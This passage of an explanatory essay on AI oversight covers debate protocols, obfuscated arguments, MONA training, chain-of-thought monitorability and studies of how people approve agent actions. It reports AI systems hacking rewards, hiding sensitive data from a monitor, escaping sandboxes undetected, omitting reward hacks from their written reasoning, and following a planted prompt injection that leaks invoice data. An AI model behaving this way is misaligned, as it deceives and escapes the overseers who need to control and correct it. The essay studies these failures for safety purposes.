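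The official could also check how much water and silt cross the border, which even a simulator that ends there has to calculate. Running it with and without the plan would show that the plan sends a higher flood peak and more silt downstream. That wouldn't show how much spare height the town's wall has, but it would give the official a reason to find out who lives downstream.

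## Does checking a plan step by step reveal what is wrong with the whole?

Decomposition is appealing because many engineers can check a single embankment, while forecasting what a whole plan will do to a river is hard. People can break down an argument for a plan in the same way. But each of the flood plan's twelve steps would pass even a careful check, because the harm comes from their combined effect. Someone also has to check whether the twelve steps are acceptable together.

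### Judges who see only one piece

Factored cognition is the idea that people can build a hard judgement out of many small ones, even if nobody making the small ones sees the whole problem. It is the basis of iterated amplification, a training method that Beth Barnes described on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then takes on a larger task and passes parts of it to the model, and a second model learns to imitate the two of them working together. After many rounds, the latest model imitates a large team whose members each do only a small job.

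The method works only if a team like that can reach good judgements. Ought (2020), a non-profit organisation, tested this with human participants. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations from the review, and a second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. A judge assessed each step without seeing the rest of the argument, and the claim passed only if every step did.

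Judges who saw only the claim were right about 20 of 51 claims, no better than guessing. Judges did better when they saw the steps, but how much better depended on the rule for combining several judges' answers. The table covers 49 arguments with about four steps each, where false claims stand in for bad plans and true claims for good ones.

| A step fails if | False claims rejected (H) | True claims rejected (F) | d′ |
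|---|---|---|---|
| The most doubtful judge gives it less than 23% | 96% | 58% | 1.5 |
| A fairly doubtful judge (25th percentile) gives it 50% or less | 64% | 50% | 0.4 |
| The middle judge gives it 75% or less | 84% | 75% | 0.3 |

The first rule looks good partly because Ought chose it after seeing the results. It also rejected more than half of the true claims. If judges doubted each step as often as they did here, and independently of the other steps, a twelve-step argument for a true claim would pass only about 8% of the time. So rejecting a plan for one weak step is a stricter test for longer plans, even if they are no worse than shorter ones.

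Ought also examined the nine false claims that passed under the second rule and found that the judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the reviewer had discussed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading, but the excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no quotation shows that something is missing. Someone who could comment only on sentences in the planner's report would have the same trouble showing that the report omits the town.

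Sometimes the evidence was spread across a whole review. One review called some activists "kids" and "brats", which made a false claim that they were in high school look plausible. Details throughout the review showed that they were older, but no short quotation did. True claims could fail for the same reason, since a reviewer can praise a film for two paragraphs without ever saying in one sentence that it is good. Ought proposed letting critics explain their objections in their own words, but had not tested this.

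### A flaw that nobody can find

A plan can also fail because of one bad step, which is harder to find in a long argument. Suppose an argument has a hundred independent steps, each 99% likely to be sound, and needs all of them. The chance that they are all sound is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%

If exactly one of the 100 steps is flawed, checking ten at random finds it 10% of the time. Finding no flaw in ten steps raises the chance that the whole argument is sound to only 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%. To be 90% sure that it is sound, the official would have to check 90 steps without making a mistake and find no flaw.

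Debate was supposed to avoid most of this work, because an opponent who knew where the weak step was could point the judge to it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two AI systems arguing about a long piece of code. The systems narrow their disagreement to which version of a library is installed, and the judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

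In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with this approach. They had people debate physics questions and found that someone defending a wrong answer could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being flawed. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, so the judge can't tell the two situations apart.

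Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number used as a challenge in code-breaking. A quick test can prove that the number has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing in two steps that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one step is false but can't reliably say which, because anyone who could do that could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because it looks so different from the honest argument, but they found no such difference in the physics debates.

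The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is. The debater chooses a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then argues that the claim supports the answer. After ten independent claims like this in support of a wrong answer, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand, so at least one is almost certainly false, though the debater doesn't know which.

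A planner could use the same method to argue that the riverbed won't rise, with a hundred statements about grain sizes, currents and dredging. A hydrologist who had watched other rivers silt up might know that the conclusion was wrong but not which statement was false. Barnes and Christiano think experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in something they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step. Similarly, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that a short piece of reasoning an AI can follow may become impossibly long once every step has to make sense to a person.

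Barnes and Christiano also encountered the flood plan's problem. Some arguments gave a misleading overall impression even though every claim in them was correct, so the opponent, who had to challenge one claim, had no wrong claim to pick. They let the opponent challenge the overall conclusion instead, by asking which answer was better given everything said in that round. This is the thirteenth question from the flood plan. A cumulative violation therefore seems easier to deal with than a hidden flaw, if the opponent notices it.

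Some long arguments still hold when a few steps are wrong. If a hundred-step argument fails only when at least ten steps are wrong, checking ten steps at random will find an error in a failed argument at least 67% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust only arguments that are robust in this way or short enough to check.

### Estimating errors without finding them

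Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the error. One AI system, the prover, argues for an answer. Another, the estimator, says how likely the parts of the argument are to be true. In outline:

1. The prover divides its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and can say that its probability is too high or too low.
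4. The prover divides that subclaim in the same way, until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

In the last round, the prover's reward is

a(v − p)

where p is the estimator's probability, v is 1 if the person judges the subclaim true and 0 if not, and a is 1 if the prover said "too low" and −1 if it said "too high". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose a hundred-step argument contains exactly one false step, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator can still reject the argument by assigning a 99% probability to each step being true and a zero probability to all of them being true. If the prover picks a step at random and claims that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of a hundred and loses 0.99 in the other, so its average reward is zero.

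In practice the prover would have to split such an argument into a few parts at a time. Two subclaims have four combinations of true and false, but a hundred have about 10³⁰, far too many for the estimator to list.

A dishonest estimator could give the same probabilities for a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts have little effect on the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

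Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 40 of 60 studies do, ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. An argument that needs all of its hundred steps has a ρ of 100, so it can be certain to fail even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong. This happens if exactly one step is always wrong but any of the hundred is equally likely to be that step.

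The objection to the flood plan is fairly stable. The twelve rises total 36 centimetres and the wall has 30 to spare, so the town would stay dry only if at least two of the steps added nothing, which gives a ρ of 6. The claim that a plan is harmless is much less stable, because it can fail if a single possible harm is real. With a hundred possible harms to rule out, ρ is 100. If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim, whether or not the claim is true. That protects people from the flood plan, but it could also stop the harmless version, which would raise F as well as H.

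Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed an error in the original definition of stability. The error had made the main theorem, which is about hidden flaws, wrong. The July 2026 version includes their correction.

The corrected theorem guarantees that the estimator wins on average over many questions, but not on any particular plan. It also requires the honest prover to have the right answers to its own subclaims, so it gives no assurance about a planner that doesn't understand silt. The honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks quickly as the debate gets deeper. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of five, it is 1/4⁶, or about 0.0002, so training would have to rely on a very weak signal.

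### Training one step at a time

Training a planner one step at a time can also stop it from learning harmful combinations of actions. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent to consider only the reward for its next step, while an overseer judges how useful that step will be later. The method resembles Christiano's approval-directed agents, which choose actions according to what an overseer would approve of.

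Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through an undesirable strategy that needs at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning can encourage this because it adds up rewards over time. If r is the reward for one step, the agent maximises

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + rᵢ₊₂ + …

usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight. A MONA agent choosing step i maximises only

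rᵢ + Aᵢ

where A is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which has to pass them. These invented numbers compare two ways of writing the tests:

| | Reward for valid tests | Later reward for the program | Overseer's approval | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tests | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
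| Thorough tests | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests because any program can pass them. Under MONA, the later reward no longer affects the choice of tests, and the overseer prefers thorough ones. The overseer doesn't need to recognise the cheating strategy.

The researchers tried this in three environments:

| Environment | Multi-step reward hack | Desired behaviour |
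|---|---|---|
| Writing tests and a program | Write correct tests that are trivially easy to pass | Write varied tests that represent the problem |
| Rewriting a loan application, then deciding on it | Hide the applicant's nationality in the text, where a monitor misses it, and use it in the decision | Decide without using nationality |
| Moving blocks in a simple grid world | Block a camera and score twice | Score with one block |

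The first two environments used a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had two steps. The grid world allowed longer sequences. In all three, ordinary training produced the hack and MONA did not. In the programming environment, the researchers did ten training runs with each method and also checked the agents' programs with high-quality tests the agents hadn't seen. Agents from ordinary training earned high rewards in training but did badly on these tests, while MONA agents earned lower rewards but did much better on the tests.

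Results improved when the overseer had better foresight, though even noisy foresight could work well. But hacking could return if approval depended on how things turned out. Hindsight feedback from real outcomes would therefore conflict with MONA, even though outcomes can expose bad advice.

Under MONA, an agent that sees further than its overseer loses some of that advantage. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. Suppose such a move is worth 0.9 in future prospects but the overseer rates it at 0.1, while an ordinary move is worth 0.5 and the overseer rates it correctly. MONA would teach the agent to play the ordinary move. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss because the overseer can't tell a brilliant strategy from a harmful one that exploits the score. They didn't recommend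 MONA for the systems of 2025, when they considered the dangers limited.

MONA also leaves the agent with a reason to manipulate the overseer into approving the current step. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an agent explain its action could make such manipulation more likely.

MONA might not prevent the flood plan. A step lasts until the agent gets a reward or a response, so if the planner submits all twelve parts together, MONA treats them as one step. If the planner submits them one at a time, it has no reason to drain a wetland to earn a later reward that the official doesn't foresee. But an official who likes draining wetlands would approve each part, and training would then teach the planner to propose them. MONA can block harmful combinations that only the planner understands, but not those that result from the official's own mistakes.

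### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

People can observe the steps of a plan, such as embankments and wetlands, more easily than the reasoning that led the planner to choose it. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring this text can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The official could search the planner's reasoning for any mention of the town.

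Checking a plan step by step helps only if the important reasoning is in the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates three properties: whether the text is legible, whether it covers all the reasoning needed to reach the answer, and whether it is faithful to how the model reached it. A twelve-step justification could be legible but leave out necessary reasoning and misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

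Coverage seems to be getting worse. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Adding up twelve rises in water level is much easier, so a planner could work out that the town will flood and never write it down.

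In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring. By December, the institute had found that recent models were better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

Watching actions alone is not a full substitute. The institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, in simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what a model can do. The monitor saw only the model's actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Mythos escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so its undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught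 nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that models that predict text better before any further training can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over what a model writes. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects more evidence for the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning. So some of the loss of monitorability comes from the same progress that makes models more useful.

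A model that can hide its reasoning doesn't necessarily do so. The Russian business publication Инк notes that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an older experiment, from 2025, on what models leave out of their explanations. Anthropic's researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. But a hint can still shape the steps a model writes even if the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test counted as faithful by other measures.

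Exame also reports a simulation by the UK institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. Its hit rate, H, was 81% when it saw only the actions, but 49% when it also saw the full written reasoning. Exame gives no false-alarm rate, so d′ is unknown, and OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the drop or give the number of records. One possibility is that plausible reasoning made the violations look acceptable. In other experiments, though, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they would have missed from the actions alone.

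*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for this kind of monitoring to work, the last being that the monitor catches the harm. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about 59% of the time.

Rewarding models for the content of their reasoning can make it less informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned of this, while noting that supervising the reasoning might also make it safer. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results of a later test from Google DeepMind's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. Over a small training run that put pressure on the written reasoning, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in the text rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking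 became 61% less frequent. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports more encouraging results from training models to write reasoning that helps a monitor predict their behaviour. The training restored much of the monitorability that earlier training had damaged, and improved it in undamaged models too. The difference seems to be what the training rewards. An official who approved plans because the reasoning sounded careful would teach the next planner to sound careful. It would be safer to base approval on the twelve steps and their total effect, and to keep the planner's reasoning out of its training so that it remains useful as evidence.

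## How people decide when AI agents ask them to approve plans and actions

Before approving the flood plan, the official needs someone to add up its twelve steps and show them the total. People who use AI agents face a smaller version of this problem every day. An agent that sends emails, edits files or spends money usually asks its user for permission before a consequential action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes some products that let the user only allow or deny a single action and others that let the user edit it first. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of a whole plan and later of the finished code.

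Researchers have recently tested how well people decide whether to approve AI agents' plans and actions. Several of their studies include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which can help researchers tell whether people are better at spotting harmful requests or are just more cautious about all requests.

### An email that looks harmless

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies cumulative violations like the one in the flood plan. In its example, an agent has to reconcile supplier invoices, and the user says that an outside auditor may see only the summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions, which lead it to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor.

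This request looks fine because the agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. To see the problem, the user has to connect the file with the copied rows, and those rows with the original instruction. An ordinary approval prompt leaves out the copying, and a full log lists it as one event among many, much as the planner's report spreads the twelve rises in water level over twelve pages.

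Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that makes the connection for the user. It follows four principles:

1. Quote the user's original restriction word for word.
2. Show the exact action that will run, taken from a trusted record and not from the agent's description, and check again if the action changes after approval.
3. State in one place what the action and the earlier steps add up to.
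4. Link each claim to the events that support it, and show missing evidence as missing.

In the invoice case, the statement above the approval buttons begins with "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The user also reads there that the agent would send this file to the auditor. The statement doesn't label this a violation, so the user still has to compare the action with the restriction.

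### Four screens and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. The tasks had up to 12 steps and involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing.

The simplest screen briefly described the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of every event in order. The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log, arranged according to the four principles.

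| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Benign actions approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

The last two columns apply the formulas for d′ (sensitivity) and c (threshold) to the paper's pooled counts, with rejections of unsafe actions as H and rejections of benign ones as F. The paper does not report these values.

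On these figures, people got better at telling unsafe actions from benign ones, and they also became more suspicious. If their ability to tell the two apart had stayed the same (d′ = 1.26) and they had only become more suspicious, rejecting 14% of benign actions, they would have rejected 57% of unsafe ones, up from 45%. With the consequence screen, they rejected 76%. Suspicion would therefore account for roughly 12 of the 31 extra percentage points, and better detection for the rest.

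The improvement in detection is less certain than the rise in suspicion. Assuming all the decisions are independent, the 95% interval for the total change in d′ is about −0.02 to 1.06, which just includes zero, while the interval for the fall in c is 0.30 to 0.84. The true uncertainty is larger because each person made 12 of the decisions.

Much of the benefit came from giving people the facts, however they were arranged. Whether the consequence screen's new arrangement helps further is harder to establish. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People also decided about five seconds faster with the consequence screen and answered slightly more questions about the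 situation correctly.

Real users would rarely see as many unsafe requests as these volunteers did. If ten in every 1,000 requests were unsafe and users rejected each kind at the same rate as the volunteers, the consequence screen would stop about three more unsafe actions and 58 more benign ones than the ordinary prompt. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for calendar entries.

People did no better with the consequence screen when an action's harm depended on several linked steps. They approved 7 of 30 such actions with the log and 7 of 30 with the screen. The numbers are small, but Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to explain such a chain, and suggest adding a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

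Part of the flood plan would suit the screen well. "Together, these steps raise the flood peak at the town by 36 centimetres" is a simple statement based on twelve figures. The silt is more like the linked steps, because the official has to follow it from the drained wetlands to the riverbed and then to the floods. A recorder could trace the invoice rows because they had been in the file for several steps when the agent asked to send it, but the floods are fifteen years away and somebody has to predict them. The official also never wrote down a restriction about the town that the screen could show.

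### Plans that look reasonable

Approving a whole plan in advance should make combined effects easier to see, because the user can look at all the steps together. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested how well people judge such plans. Their 248 participants worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, including changing currency, repaying a credit card and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and others could do neither.

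Three of the plans were good and three had flaws. For example, in the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent carried out only one. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result. Across the four groups, between 3% and 27% of participants distrusted a flawed plan, and between 75% and 97% trusted a good one.

High trust in good plans doesn't show that people can judge plans if they trust nearly every plan. The 127 people who couldn't edit the plans all judged the same ones. Calculated from the published shares, their distrust was 13% for both the flawed plans and the good ones, so d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was about zero.

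This result is tentative because it rests on three plans of each kind, for different tasks. The experts' ratings also didn't always match how well the agent did. When it worked alone, the agent repaid the credit card correctly 78% of the time despite a flawed plan, but got the trip right only 6% of the time from a plan the experts considered excellent. On the trip, it tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. People therefore still need to watch how an agent carries out a good plan after they approve it. In the official's case, the contractor might open the gates late.

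Letting people edit the plans slightly improved the plan for the currency task and raised the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also made good plans worse. For an alarm-setting task, the average rating of a perfect plan fell from 5 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. Having people check each action raised the share of correct results for the trip from 6% to about 23%, but brought no consistent improvement overall. Editing plans and checking actions both demanded more of people, and neither made their trust more accurate.

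The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. Newer agents would probably avoid the currency mistake, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to notice.

Asking an agent to revise its plan could make people less critical. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people judge plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong. On average, people judged 1.52 of two plans correctly when they saw the original, and 1.38 when they had first chosen a line for the model to rewrite the plan from. Their trust was higher after the rewrite (4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85).

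Neither difference was statistically significant. The trust ratings are also hard to compare, because people who saw the original plan had just learned whether it was right, while those who asked for a revision had not. But the combination is worth testing in a larger study, because an official who has asked for two changes to a plan may feel they have checked it.

In the same experiment, showing people an explanation before they decided raised the score significantly, from 1.52 to 1.76. The explanation stated whether the plan was correct. An official would seldom have such a reliable answer.

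### More confident without catching more errors

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined how people check an agent's work after it finishes. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent searched websites to answer questions, such as how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium.

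In the first study, people used the existing display, a long record of text and screenshots. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at a task about aquarium prices ended in a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three people noticed.

The second study compared shorter displays. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The questions differed between displays, so this is only a rough comparison. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the process looked reasonable. The flood plan would also look reasonable to someone who read its twelve steps in order.

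For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues improved the checklist and linked each item to the record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the checklist. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to find an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

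People found errors faster but didn't find more of them. The published averages work out to 13 of 24 wrong answers caught with each display. Accuracy rose slightly because people accepted two correct answers that had been rejected with the original display. Confidence changed most among people who were wrong, but the size of that change is very uncertain because there were only 11 such judgements per display.

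All of these people knew they were there to look for errors, and they still missed nearly half. Programmers had a similar problem in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), where 36 participants worked with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed its tests. They readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling confident, because they ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect or misread evidence that did.

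Skill at reviewing finished work may not carry over to approving actions in advance. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), an AI supervisor that was among the best at diagnosing failed runs was the worst at preventing failures.

### Rules written in advance

If people make poor decisions when an agent interrupts them, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this by having 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

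One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a language model allowed some actions and sent the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automatic check first | Own rules first |
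|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). All three groups allowed nearly all of the required actions.

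The rules themselves did little direct damage, because people set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to them each time. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and users approved the other 133 when the agent asked. For private information, "never" would have blocked every case of overreach without stopping any required action, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

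It isn't clear why this group approved so much. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risks. Part of the gap in approval rates must arise because people who chose "never" received no requests of that kind, which left the more willing people to answer them. But that can't explain why the group blocked less overall, since the total includes everything the "never" rules stopped.

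Overreach also isn't always harmful. The agent asked 31 people in this group about phoning the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them said yes. Many travellers would welcome such a call. Yan also added 19 people to the group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them.

The official's rules are more useful if they determine whether a plan is approved. The rule "Ask me about any work that affects neighbouring regions" would make the official review the flood plan one embankment at a time. The rule "Reject any plan that raises the total flood peak at a town above the height of its wall" would stop the plan, if someone calculated the total.

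### After fifty prompts

People in these experiments made a few dozen decisions at most. Someone who works with an agent all day may see hundreds of requests, nearly all harmless. People respond less to a prompt the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

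Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence about their judgement, because most of the requests are probably safe. In a more informative test, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's figures. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 89%, and its performance didn't decline. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, since it published the data to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default, but the gap is very large.

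The fall from 17% to 5% could mean that people stopped reading or that they needed more suspicion before they objected. Suppose they refused 3% of safe commands at the start, which gives a d′ of about 0.9. If they later refused only 0.5% of safe commands, d′ would have stayed the same and only their threshold for objecting would have changed. If they still refused 3%, d′ would have fallen to about 0.2. A clearer screen might help people who have stopped reading because the text is tedious. People who have learned to expect safe commands may need fewer requests, or a higher share of requests that matter.

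People who review AI agents' code for real software projects also approve more of it over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents submitted to public projects. The 400 reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Their approval rate for code written by people fell over the same months, so they hadn't become more lenient in general.

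Some of this trust may be warranted, because the agents' makers updated them during the study and Yu and colleagues couldn't measure whether the code improved. The reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. Habituation could explain this, but so could better code, which would need fewer comments.

Poor approval prompts probably make habituation worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

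Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, according to Hyrax, which infers that developers read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. That would be a reason to ask for approval rarely and about larger things. But the rejections don't show that people reject the right plans. People may reject a plan that would work because they prefer another approach, and participants in He and colleagues' study did not reject the right plans.

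Attackers can also exploit habituation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. A planner that learned from officials' approvals could also learn to tire them out, without any plan to deceive, if they approved requests more easily late in a long series.

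### When the summary is wrong

The consequence statements that Hossain and colleagues showed to volunteers were all correct. In real use, an automatic monitor would have to work out the consequences from its record of the agent's actions. In a separate test without human participants, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. It found 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 60 of 80 when the attacks were adapted to evade it.

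A wrong summary could do more harm than no summary. Suppose the monitor misses a quarter of cumulative violations, as it did under those attacks, and the consequence screen makes the missed ones look harmless. If people approve those as often as benign actions (86% of the time) and the rest as often as they did in the experiment (27.5%), they would approve 42% of all cumulative violations, compared with 36% for people who read the log in the experiment.

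We don't know how readily people would accept a wrong summary. Hossain and colleagues call for a study with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries, but none of the experiments described here does this. The closest is Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study of a checklist. If the agent's record wrongly listed a requirement as met, the checklist repeated the mistake, in some cases with a green tick. But the study didn't compare correct ticks with incorrect ones.

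Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested 303 people and found that many failed to notice deception carried out through an agent. They recommend warnings that interrupt people and evidence that takes little effort to check. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had 22 people do tasks on manipulative websites, either alone or while overseeing an agent. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

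Automatic blocking can prevent some unsafe actions without relying on a reviewer. When Hossain and colleagues let the monitor block every action that it flagged or couldn't assess, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and another in 7 instead of 58. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 benign tasks. They suggest letting the monitor block clear violations and sending people only the uncertain cases, with a note of what evidence is missing. People would then see fewer requests, which should slow habituation, but they would never see violations that the monitor missed.

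An experiment on wrong summaries could show people the same actions with a correct summary, an incomplete one or a false one. It would need false alarms about benign actions as well as false reassurance about unsafe ones, so that people couldn't do well by distrusting every summary. The wrong summaries should be rare and appear only after people have had time to learn that the summaries are usually right. Researchers could calculate d′ separately for each kind of summary and record how often people open the evidence behind it.

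For the flood plan, the false statement might be that the twelve steps raise the flood peak at the town by 26 centimetres, safely below the 30 that the wall can take. A link beside it would open the twelve figures. The official could add them up in a few seconds, but only if they open the link.

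## Does showing each plan's worst case help?

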